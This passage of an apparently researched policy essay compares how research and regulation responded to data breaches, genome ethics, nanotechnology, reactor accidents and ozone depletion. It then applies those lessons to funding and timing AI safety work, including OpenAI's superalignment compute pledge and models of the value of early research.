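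*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. The study compared reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in states that passed laws at different times. An earlier version that used less data had found no effect, according to a note by Romanosky reproduced in *Recommended* (Dissent, 2010). Stricter laws did not work better than weaker ones.

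The estimate may be too high. An earlier version of the paper by Romanosky and colleagues, which gives a reduction of 5.7 percent, shows that their model measures the change in all reported identity theft, including theft from wallets and rubbish bins. If breaches cause at most about 35 percent of identity theft, a 6 percent fall in the total means that theft caused by breaches fell by at least a sixth. That would be a large effect, given how few people act on the notices. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people affected accepted free credit monitoring. In a survey, 44 percent of identity theft victims had ignored their letters.

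Later studies disagree about the effects of breach notification laws. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) found that basic laws reduced identity theft reports by 3 to 5 percent, while requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced them by about 10 percent. Laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches increased reports by 5 percent. But *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data. The laws themselves bring more breaches to light, which could hide a real decline in the number of breaches. This problem is less serious for the result on misuse.

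Companies seem to suffer little when customers learn of a breach. In 2014 the American hardware chain Home Depot disclosed that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) compared 188 of its stores with a rival Lowe's within three miles to 114 without one. They expected angry customers to leave mainly where there was an alternative, but found no decline in sales over the next ten weeks.

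The estimate for sales is so imprecise that sales could have fallen by 15 percent, but the estimate for store visits makes a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely. The method would also miss any loss that both groups of stores shared. Still, the retailer TJX had a similar experience. It disclosed a breach in 2007 that cost it $178 million, and a year later its quarterly profit was up 47 percent.

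Together, these studies suggest that disclosure laws reduced identity theft slightly, probably more by alerting people and regulators than by putting pressure on companies. Notifying customers of a breach does little to change a company's incentives if they keep buying from it.

### Why there was no surge

The most obvious explanation is that no cyberattack is known to have killed large numbers of people. WannaCry forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, but the harm was hard to trace to individual patients. The quick response to the Colonial attack suggests that visible disruption can partly substitute for deaths in prompting action. An event can also prompt action without casualties if people see it as a threat to national security, as Americans saw Sputnik. Many cyberattacks by foreign governments may not be seen this way because they are spying, which the victims'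 own governments also do.

People may also have become used to breaches. The ignored letters support this explanation for individuals, but the evidence for governments is weaker. SolarWinds and Colonial came less than five months apart, and the executive order, the pipeline directive and the reporting law all followed within ten months of the second attack.

Secrecy probably delayed the early growth. The Ware report stayed classified while researchers were designing the internet's basic rules, and before 2003 most companies could keep a breach secret. But secrecy cannot explain the later pattern, because spending continued to grow gradually after disclosure laws made thousands of breaches public.

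A better explanation for the steady pace is that thousands of companies make their own spending decisions. Congress could multiply the budget for AIDS research or biodefence with a few votes, but no single body decides how much the world spends on computer security. Each company weighs the cost against its own losses, which grow as it moves more of its business online. Most companies never experience a national attack directly, so such an attack changes their calculations only slightly. This also helps explain why private spending has not collapsed between incidents.

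The type of spending explains the disappointing results better than it explains the slow growth. Gartner's figures cover customer spending on security software, services and network equipment. These products can stop many attacks, but customers have to keep paying for them as new software brings new flaws. Kesari cites the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, who criticise data security laws for focusing on the organisations that attackers breach rather than the companies that write vulnerable software.

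The European Union has begun to regulate those companies. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, requires makers of software and connected devices to design their products securely and fix flaws for years after sale. The act's main requirements apply from December 2027, 39 years after the Morris worm.

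## Reserving a share of a programme for ethics and safety

The Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of human DNA, reserved part of its budget for research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Its planners tried to fund the study of possible harms from the start, whereas governments made software companies responsible for security flaws only after the companies had sold products for decades.

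### Watson's announcement and the 5 percent floor

The idea came from James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and became head of NIH's genome office in 1988. Eric Juengst, the first head of NIH's ELSI branch, writes in *Self-Critical Federal Science* (1996) that Watson promised 3 to 5 percent of the budget for such studies while answering a reporter's question at a press conference that October. Juengst adds that the earmark surprised the congressional subcommittee that funds NIH, although people often think Congress imposed it.

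The project had not harmed anyone, but Americans remembered the eugenics movement, which had led states to sterilise people by force. Genetic tests would also predict many diseases that doctors could not yet treat, and insurers or employers might use the results to refuse people cover or jobs.

The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, reserved 3 percent after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. In June 1993, 56 months after Watson's announcement, Congress required NIH's genome centre to spend "not less than 5 percent" on ethical and legal issues. The law, as reproduced on PolicyRisk, makes an exception for years when the director certifies that too few proposals on ethics meet NIH's standards.

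The table compares ELSI spending reported by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), as the NIH centre is now called, with the project budgets in the Department of Energy's *Budget*.

| Fiscal year | NIH genome budget ($ million) | NIH ELSI spending ($ million) | NIH share | Energy Department share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 59.5 | 1.5 | 2.5% | 0% |
| 1991 | 87.4 | 3.9 | 4.5% | 3.0% |
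| 1993 | 106.1 | 5.3 | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 1995 | 153.8 | 5.3 | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 1997 | 188.9 | 7.0 | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 1999 | 225.7 | 10.6 | 4.7% | 2.9% |

By this calculation, NIH's share fell below 5 percent just after 5 percent became the legal minimum. But NHGRI's *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program* reports an average of 5.1 percent for 1992 to 1995, and gives $6.3 million for 1995 instead of $5.3 million. The review probably counted more activities as ELSI and divided by a smaller total. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that from 2018 to 2021 the share was between 5.1 and 5.4 percent of the extramural budget, which leaves out NHGRI's own laboratories.

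Over the 1990s, the two agencies spent about $77 million on ELSI, or 3.7 percent of the project's $2.1 billion. The Energy Department ended its programme once the first genome sequence was complete, but NIH's has continued. *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014) summarises a 2014 review of the NIH programme's history by its director, Jean McEwen, and colleagues, and puts total spending at nearly $317 million on more than 480 projects. By 2021 the programme was receiving $23 million a year.

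### What the money bought

According to Dolan and her co-authors, there was almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology before the programme. A decade later, NHGRI's *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000) concluded that the two agencies had established a new field of research. In 2020, 18 percent of NIH's ELSI budget, about $4 million, went to training. Other countries copied the earmark. In 2001, for example, the Dutch government reserved 4 percent of a €189 million genomics budget for similar work.

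The programme's clearest practical results were in medicine. In 1991 it invited proposals on screening people for the gene that causes cystic fibrosis, and funded seven studies. Their findings informed an NIH conference in 1997, and two medical colleges based their guidelines on the conference's recommendations, according to Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, both former directors of the programme, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*.

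The programme also changed how the genome project recruited DNA donors. In 1995 it emerged that most of the DNA for the first sequence would come from one person. The scientists thought this was acceptable because they had removed the donor's name, but ELSI specialists pointed out that if anyone identified the donor, the sequence could also reveal genetic information about the donor's relatives. The project recruited more donors under better consent rules, which may have slowed the work.

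The programme's part in anti-discrimination law is harder to assess. In 1993 a task force recommended that health insurers not use genetic information to deny or limit cover. In 1995, after discussions with ELSI staff and researchers, the federal employment commission extended disability protections to people whom employers treated unfairly because of their genes. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill on health insurance the same year, and Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008. The act covers health insurance and employment but not life insurance.

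Most of the people who credit the programme with influencing this law worked for it or received its grants. Patients' groups and members of Congress also campaigned for the law for more than a decade. ELSI research probably had more influence on the content of the proposals than on their passage.

### Who could act on the findings

Hanna (1995) argues in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* that the programme's basic flaw was that it had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to people who had it. Its researchers mostly published in academic journals. A House committee had made the same complaint in 1992 and wanted an independent body to review policy.

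The programme also paid little attention to the dispute over patents on gene fragments, one of the first the project caused. Commercialisation was on its list of research topics, but Hanna found only one directly relevant grant, of $100,000. The dispute later contributed to Watson's resignation.

A working group of outside experts was supposed to develop policy, but it depended on the agencies whose work it examined. In early 1996, Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed its plan for a book on behavioural genetics. The group's chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in protest. Her temporary replacement, the sociologist Troy Duster, wanted the group to be independent and suggested splitting the budget equally between genome science and its social consequences. That December, NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* found the group's responsibilities "much too broad" for any single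 body. The remaining members resigned, and policy work moved to other committees, including one that advised the health secretary.

Some critics think Watson intended the programme to be weak. Andrews reported him saying that he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". This evidence is second-hand, and Andrews had fallen out with the project. But Watson also wanted Jonathan Beckwith, a well-known sceptic of the project, in the group, and he suggested that ELSI's share could rise to 10 percent. Both choices would have been strange if he had wanted only a show of concern.

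Juengst defends the programme as an "un-commission", a community of independent experts that could respond to unanticipated problems. The changes in how genome research was conducted support him. But he accepts that the programme could not ask whether the genome project was worth its cost compared with other uses of public money. Its grantees could influence how scientists collected DNA but could not stop the sequencing. Dolan and her co-authors conclude that agencies outside NIH should make national science policy. That would deal with the conflict of interest, though an outside body would find it harder to spot a problem such as the single donor.

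### What counted as nanotechnology safety

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal research on materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. A 2003 law required it to consider environmental and ethical concerns but did not reserve a share of its budget for them. Agencies reported how much of their research funding went to environment, health and safety, and the initiative added up the figures. The amounts below are rounded from its budget reports.

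| Fiscal year | Whole initiative ($ million) | Environment, health and safety ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,350 | 38 | 2.8% |
| 2007 | 1,425 | 48 | 3.4% |
| 2008 | 1,550 | 68 | 4.4% |
| 2009 | 1,700 | 75 | 4.4% |

In December 2008 the National Research Council criticised the 2006 count. The government had listed 246 projects as relevant to safety, but many were mainly about basic science or new applications, such as medical treatments. The council concluded that spending aimed specifically at the risks was far lower than the government's figures suggested. A separate review by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a think-tank programme in Washington, classed only about $13 million of the 2006 research, or 1 percent of the initiative's budget, as highly relevant to risk.

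The wider count has some justification, because a study of how tiny particles move through the body can help both drug designers and toxicologists. But the count could also grow because projects are relabelled. An earmark would not have prevented this, and might have given agencies another reason to classify work generously. A better safeguard is for an outside body to publish the list of projects and judge how relevant each one is, as both reviews did.

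### When the programme grows tenfold

A share of s from a budget of B provides s × B for safety. The ratio of safety spending to everything else is

s × B / (B − s × B) = s / (1 − s)

B cancels out, so growth in the programme doesn't change the ratio. The table shows this for a programme that grows from $100 million to $1 billion.

| Rule | Safety money before | Safety money after | Ratio before | Ratio after |
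|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent share | $5 million | $50 million | 1 to 19 | 1 to 19 |
| Fixed sum of $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | 1 to 19 | 1 to 199 |
| One-third share | $33 million | $333 million | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

Under the 5 percent rule, safety effort grows tenfold when the programme does. This could look like a surge, but the ratio of safety effort to the work it is supposed to keep up with stays the same. Whether this is a problem depends on the hazard. A law against genetic discrimination needs drafting only once, however many genomes scientists sequence, so ten times the money is a real gain. But each new genetic test may need its own study of how patients use the results, and then the ratio matters more.

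A fixed sum makes more sense when someone can estimate what the research will cost. In 2005 the campaign group Environmental Defense asked for at least $100 million a year for research on the risks of nanotechnology, based partly on the cost of testing materials. However, a fixed sum becomes outdated if the programme grows faster than expected. A share adjusts automatically, but it also falls when the programme's budget is cut, even if products already in use still need study.

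Either rule can provide more money than a small field can use well. NIH's ELSI branch received just over 20 applications in its first year and about 75 a year after that, and funded between a fifth and a quarter of them. These figures suggest that the branch had enough applicants for a budget of a few million dollars, but they don't suggest that it could have used Duster's 50 percent.

### Proposed and pledged shares for AI

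The best-known proposal for AI would set aside much more than 5 percent. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

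Publications are a poor guide to spending, but if safety currently received 2 percent of spending, raising its share to a third would mean spending almost seventeen times as much on it, even if the total did not grow. As with the doubling of NIH's budget, a gradual rise would probably achieve more for the money than a sudden one. Bengio and his co-authors justify the one-third figure by the scale of the risks and do not calculate how much research is needed, so it is best read as a judgement about priorities.

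The definition of safety work would matter even more in AI than it did in nanotechnology. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reach a one-third share for safety by counting work it would have done anyway.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the work, to be used over four years. This was closer to a fixed amount than a share. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to 2 percent of the new total.

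The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to the pledged 20 percent and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests. That summer, OpenAI told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, though its 2023 announcement had presented the computing power as part of the new team's effort. The statement to senators gave no usage figures, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was meeting the pledge under either definition.

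The same executives controlled the computing power and decided what counted as safety, and no law set a minimum. NIH's genome centre also defined its own terms, but it had to report to Congress and published its spending, so others could check its calculations.

Recent measures of AI safety work mostly count people or papers. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as governance. The technical group would be 1.2 percent of the world's AI researchers if there were 50,000 of them, and 0.3 percent if there were 200,000. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that papers on responsible AI at leading conferences rose by 29 percent, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024. That count includes subjects such as privacy and fairness. The conferences were also growing,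 so the share of papers on responsible AI may have risen much less.

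## Which features of a hazard lead to useful effort

The genome project's planners set aside money for ethics before the project had harmed anyone. Most other surges followed an event, and seemingly similar events have led to very different responses. Nuclear power station accidents allow an unusually good comparison because the same international agency dealt with three of them over 32 years.

### Three reactor accidents

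In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list by the research group AI Impacts, rates the harm as too small to measure. The accident reinforced American safety rules that were already tightening, but it did not lead to a treaty. By 1982 the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States had asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to prepare a convention on nuclear safety and mutual help after accidents. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), the prevailing view was that a treaty would take time, so the agency should first write voluntary guidelines that negotiators might use later. The IAEA issued guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985.

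On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to convene experts. Experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and agreed on two draft conventions by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the accident. One convention obliges countries to warn others of accidents that could spread radiation across a border, and the other sets out how to request and provide help. Both were in force by the end of February 1987, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*.

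The conventions passed quickly partly because they required little of countries. The duty to warn does not cover nuclear weapons, and a country can require that the information it gives be kept confidential, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay after Chernobyl on officials who had not realised that contamination would cross the border. If he was right, the new convention might not have led them to report sooner, because the duty applies only to accidents that could affect another country.

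Neither convention made reactors safer. The IAEA raised its safety budget from $6 million to $8 million a year and planned to increase its voluntary inspections from three a year to 20 by 1988. At that rate, inspecting the world's roughly 390 plants would take nearly 20 years. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety commits countries to a high level of safety and has them review one another's reports every three years, but it sets no technical benchmarks.

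In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima. Japan shut down all its reactors, though it later restarted some, and Germany decided to close its own permanently. Most countries with nuclear power reassessed their plants, but internationally governments agreed only on a voluntary action plan. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) describes how Russia and Switzerland proposed making international reviews and safety standards compulsory, which China, India and the United States rejected as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

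Switzerland tried again in December 2013 by proposing an amendment to the 1994 convention. Countries would have to design new plants to avoid long-term contamination outside the site, and apply the same objective when deciding how to improve existing plants. European governments had long required expensive upgrades, and most supported the amendment. The United States opposed it because it feared that many of its older plants would have to close. Russia also opposed it, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. In February 2015 the parties instead adopted a declaration, which the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) describes as a political commitment. The declaration calls for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements to existing plants.

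In 1986 governments had no general treaty on nuclear accident warnings or assistance, and they could provide both with little burden. By 2011 treaties covered these duties, so the remaining proposals were the more burdensome ones. The failure after Fukushima therefore does not show that governments had become less willing to cooperate.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted a convention in Vienna, agreeing to cooperate on research and letting the United Nations Environment Programme begin negotiating limits. Two months later, scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. The Montreal Protocol,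 which limited CFC production, followed on 16 September 1987, 13 years after the hypothesis but only 28 months after the report of the hole.

When delegates signed the Montreal Protocol, the ozone hole had not yet proved the scientists right and companies did not have substitutes fully ready, contrary to a common account. Benedick (2005), who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told a Senate committee that most scientists then considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Ground-level measurements had shown no increase in ultraviolet light. According to Scientific American's *How the Montreal Protocol Helped Save Earth from a Climate Time Bomb*, research flights into the hole in 1987 produced the evidence that settled the matter. Those flights were still under way when the delegates signed.

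The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, identified a leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, as Dialogue Earth reports. But *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) shows that the Montreal Protocol increased research on substitutes. Dugoua compared the substitutes with chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. In a working-paper version of the study, patents on substitutes rose by 400 percent relative to the comparison group after the treaty was signed, and scientific articles by 500 percent. Some chemists may have switched from the comparison chemicals, which would exaggerate the effect, but switching alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

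These accounts are compatible, because a company can know about a suitable chemical for years without having much reason to test it fully or learn to make it cheaply. The treaty gave companies that reason by limiting the product they already sold. Dugoua argues that cheaper substitutes then allowed governments to tighten the limits in later agreements.

The world has since phased out nearly 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances, though the Antarctic hole may not heal until 2066, according to Hakai Magazine. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* estimates that 2.3 million skin cancer deaths were avoided in the United States alone. The estimate depends on a model of a world without the treaty, so the phase-out is firmer evidence.

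### The cases side by side

The lags in this table are measured to different milestones, and the growth figures cover different kinds of effort, so the rows can't be ranked by either column. A dash means there is no usable evidence.

| Case | Lag | Growth | Persistence | Main target | Evidence of reduced harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 25 months to first dedicated appropriation | Doubled every 1.3 years, 1984–90 | Still growing in 1997 | The disease's causes, then treatment | Strong: effective drugs from 1996 |
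| COVID-19 | 5 months to plateau in papers | Monthly papers up more than 100-fold | 43% after 2 years (preprints) | Treatments, vaccines and much else | Strong: dexamethasone and vaccines |
| Nuclear arms control | 16 years to a US agency | – | 73% after 4 years (agency's permanent staff, 1979–83) | Tests, missile defences and the spread of weapons | Moderate: less fallout, and fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy predicted |
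| Climate change | 16 years to binding limits | Doubling time of 5.3 years (US climate science, 1991–95) | 76% after 11 years | Satellites, later clean energy | Weak: cheaper solar power, but higher emissions |
| Sputnik | 12 months to NASA's opening | Doubled every 1.7 years (NASA, 1961–66) | About 20% after 9 years (share of federal spending) | Rockets, missiles and education | Indirect: satellites that could check missile forces |
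| September 11 attacks | 4 months to biodefence appropriation | Doubled every 1.1 years, 2001–05 | 95% after 6 years | Detecting attacks and treating victims | – |
| Cybersecurity | Weeks to a response centre | Doubled every 6.9 years, 2014–24 | – | Products that customers buy | Weak: slightly less identity theft |
| Genome ethics | 56 months to a legal minimum | Doubled every 3.2 years (NIH, 1990–99) | Larger in 2021 than in 1999 | Academic research and training | Indirect: guidelines on genetic testing |
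| Chernobyl | 5 months to two conventions | IAEA safety budget up by a third | – | Warning and assistance | – |
| Ozone | 28 months from report of the hole to treaty | Patents on substitutes up 400% relative to similar chemicals | – | Ending CFC production | Strong: production nearly eliminated |

Faster responses did not reliably bring better results. Spending on AIDS research and biodefence grew at similar rates, but AIDS research contributed to drugs that saved millions of people, while nobody can show that biodefence prevented an attack. The ozone treaty took much longer to negotiate than the Chernobyl conventions, yet there is far better evidence that it reduced harm.

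### Five conditions for a binding agreement

One explanation for these differences is that an event leads to an international agreement when five conditions hold: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are aligned, and a solution is available. The ratings below are judgements, and a reasonable reader could reverse some of them.

| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Available solution | Binding agreement |
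|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | None |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes, but costly | None |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Partly | Montreal Protocol |
| Climate change | Yes | Increasingly | Yes | No | Yes, but costly | Kyoto Protocol, without the United States |
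| COVID-19 | Yes | Origin disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Pandemic Agreement, adopted without its central details |

All six cases had an institution, so institutions can't explain the differences between them, and we can't tell from these cases whether an agreement is possible without one. Institutions probably affect how quickly negotiators reach agreement. The IAEA, for example, already had both Cold War blocs as members, and its staff and guidelines gave negotiators a starting point.

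A clear cause also does not distinguish the hazards that drew a successful response from those that did not. The cause of the Fukushima accident was clear, but no binding agreement followed. Delegates signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still debating what caused the ozone hole.

Cross-border harm is a better predictor of treaties. It was absent or small in the two cases without an agreement, which is a good reason to think it matters. It does not guarantee a strong treaty, as climate change and COVID-19 show. It matters little for national effort, since AIDS research and biodefence grew quickly because Americans were worried about harm at home.

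Aligned interests fit the outcomes best, but the test is partly circular, because it is easy to decide that governments' interests were aligned once they have signed something. A better test, which can be applied before a vote, is how heavy a burden the agreement would place on the governments whose consent it needs. The Chernobyl conventions imposed almost no burden, and the warning convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The Swiss amendment, by contrast, could have closed American reactors.

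Cost also helps explain why available solutions are only sometimes used. Engineers knew how to improve old reactors in 2011, and European owners were already paying for it, but the United States did not want to impose the expense. The same reasoning fits the 1963 test ban, which still allowed underground testing, and the US Senate's opposition to climate limits.

The easiest agreements to sign are often those that change least, so the conditions that allow a quick agreement are a poor guide to its value. The ozone treaty avoided this problem because it started with limits that governments would accept and then made stricter limits cheaper to meet.

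### Organised groups, products and rivalry

The five conditions were written for treaties, but most of the effort in the main cases was national. Three other features seem to matter for national effort.

People affected by a hazard can sometimes organise to influence research. AIDS activists changed how researchers ran trials, and diseases with more advocates received more money. But effort can surge without organised victims. COVID-19 research grew before patients had time to organise, and the ozone treaty protected future skin cancer patients, who could not campaign. Professional groups can partly substitute for organised victims by keeping a hazard under discussion between disasters, as American earthquake engineers did.

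Effort is more likely to last when it leads to a product that someone can sell. Companies kept spending on cybersecurity between major incidents, and solar manufacturers kept cutting costs after governments had created a market. But a product can sell without reducing harm, as insecure software does.

Companies may also oppose safety rules that favour a competitor. After Fukushima, reactor makers worried about what the Swiss amendment would require. The American AP1000 reactor is designed to hold a melting core inside its vessel, while the French EPR has a separate structure to catch it. Hibbs reports that companies urged their governments not to accept requirements that would single out their designs, and thinks this may have influenced how important nuclear countries responded. DuPont, by contrast, could hope to sell substitutes to its CFC customers.

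People may also see an event as a sign that a rival is ahead. Americans saw Sputnik this way, and most of the new money went into moving faster. The Soviet Union was still a rival in 1986, but governments treated fallout from Chernobyl as a shared danger. Rivalry predicts the aim of a surge better than its size, since biodefence grew even faster than NASA without a race against another country. Useful work can still happen during a rivalry, as it did with spy satellites.

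### Large surges and useful ones

Spending grew fastest when one legislature controlled the money and its members saw an urgent threat, as with AIDS, the space race and biodefence. Having a single funder was not enough, since Congress also funded climate science, and that funding grew much more slowly.

The most useful surges built on earlier research, which probably mattered more to the first AIDS drug and the COVID-19 vaccines than how fast budgets grew afterwards. Earlier research was not enough for climate change, where cutting emissions remained expensive.

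Effort also needs to reach people who can act on the hazard. The genome programme's ethics researchers had no authority over policy, while the ozone treaty directly limited the production of harmful chemicals such as CFCs. A small number of companies made much of the world's CFCs, so governments had fewer firms to regulate than they would have if they were limiting carbon dioxide. This may explain some of the success that people attribute to good treaty design.

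Frequent harm makes it easier to correct mistakes. Doctors treating COVID-19 could find out within months which drugs worked, while biodefence officials had few attacks to learn from. But frequent harm also biases the comparison, because it makes reductions in harm easier to measure. Work on nuclear war or bioterrorism may have achieved more than anyone can demonstrate. Hibbs makes a similar point about the 1994 nuclear convention, which may have raised standards even though its success "can't really be quantified".

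### What the famous cases leave out

The comparison covers only ten cases, too few to cover the 256 possible combinations of eight conditions that are each present or absent. Many of the conditions also occur together. For example, Chernobyl differed from Three Mile Island in the amount of harm, its spread across borders and the secrecy that followed, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered most. The cases are also famous largely because people responded to them, and there is no complete list of alarming events that drew no response.

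AI Impacts' list of twelve warning signs from nuclear power, fossil fuels, CFCs, genetically modified crops and medical research offers a little evidence. It rates each sign for harm and for relevance to the problem that activists wanted to address. Harm does not predict the response well. Three Mile Island did no measurable harm but still reinforced American nuclear regulation. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but the suspicion that it came from a laboratory led to no significant change in policy on virus research. This comparison is imperfect because the origin of the virus is disputed.

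Relevance doesn't predict the response well either, because an event can strengthen the response to a hazard it has little to do with. The list links mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep to European restrictions on genetically modified crops, although it rates the relevance of both as low.

The list is still far from a random sample. Only one of the twelve entries clearly led to no significant policy change, and the effect of another, extreme weather, is uncertain. AI Impacts credits both the Tuskegee syphilis study and the Willowbrook hepatitis study with the American research ethics law of 1974, so these two entries are not independent successes. It also warns that it checked some examples less thoroughly than others.

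A better check is to start with countries instead of famous events. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries that had scored their own progress on reducing disaster risk from 1 to 5. For each country, they calculated

Policy change = average score in 2011–15 − average score in 2007–11

They compared this change with the number of natural hazard events, such as floods and storms, in 2007–11, and with the resulting deaths, economic losses and people affected. They divided each measure by the country's long-term average to show whether the period was worse than usual. Countries that had suffered more than usual did not improve their policies more. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative.

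Individual countries varied widely. Chile and Japan both had far more deaths than usual, yet Chile's score rose by 0.85 while Japan's hardly changed. Australia had nearly three times its usual number of deaths and Canada less than half, but neither country's score moved by more than 0.05.

The scores are a crude measure. A government may give itself a lower score after a disaster exposes its weaknesses, which could hide a real improvement. The overall score also averages progress on 22 activities, so one good new law might barely change it. The study covers only natural hazards over eight years, and a few exceptional disasters could still have large effects. Even so, it includes many countries where a bad period changed little, which a collection of famous events leaves out.

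## Which parallels hold for AI safety and governance

People who work on AI safety cannot count on a surge in research and policy work after a bad period, because such periods often change little. They still have to guess how much work others will do later, because that affects what is worth doing now.

### How later effort changes the value of work now

Early researchers are more likely to work on the wrong thing, or on something that ordinary AI researchers would have done anyway. For these reasons, Ord thought in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that specific research at that time could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as research done later. He made an exception for recruiting people, building skills and correcting a field's direction, which benefit from an early start.

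Cotton-Barratt put part of this argument into a model. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the work it needs could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work:

P = a + b × ln(E)

E is all the work anyone does before the solution is needed, and a and b are constants. One more unit of work adds about b/E to the chance of success.

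Suppose researchers have put 100 years of work into a problem. If nobody else joins them before the deadline, one more year of work adds b/100. If a surge brings in another 900 years of work by then, the total is 1,000 and the extra year adds only b/1,000, which is 90 percent less.

But the surge might come too late. If there is a 20 percent chance that the deadline falls before it, the extra year is worth

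0.2 × b/100 + 0.8 × b/1,000 = 0.0028b

That is nearly three times its value when the surge is certain to arrive in time. More than 70 percent of the higher figure comes from the unlikely case in which the surge arrives too late. This favours work that would help if dangerous AI arrived soon, because nobody can do that work afterwards.

Field-building changes the answer again if existing researchers attract new ones, so that the field grows in proportion to its size. An extra year of work at the start then keeps the field 1 percent larger, and the total by the deadline is 1,010 years instead of 1,000. The ten additional years are worth about b/1,000 each, or b/100 together, so the later growth no longer reduces the value of starting early. This holds only if the early researchers cause the growth. If a public shock brings in 900 years of work regardless, recruiting someone who would have come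 anyway adds very little, and it is probably more useful to train supervisors and develop research questions for the newcomers.

Cotton-Barratt compared work for a world in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015 with work for one in which it arrives 20 to 70 years after. By his colleagues' median estimates, the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the later case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these figures makes work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable. In his second model, he assumed that early work drives all later growth, and work on the later case was about 50% more valuable.

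These results are fragile because each quantity is based on five to eight guesses, all from one Oxford institute. The first model gives 3.3, but combining the lowest guesses gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153. More than half of the early period has also passed.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later model of when philanthropists should spend their money, argues for spending more now. It estimated that funding connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had grown by about 37 percent a year from 2015 to 2021. One of the funders it named, the FTX Foundation, collapsed in November 2022. Money expected later may not arrive, which is another reason not to discount present work too heavily.

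### Five parallels, and where they break

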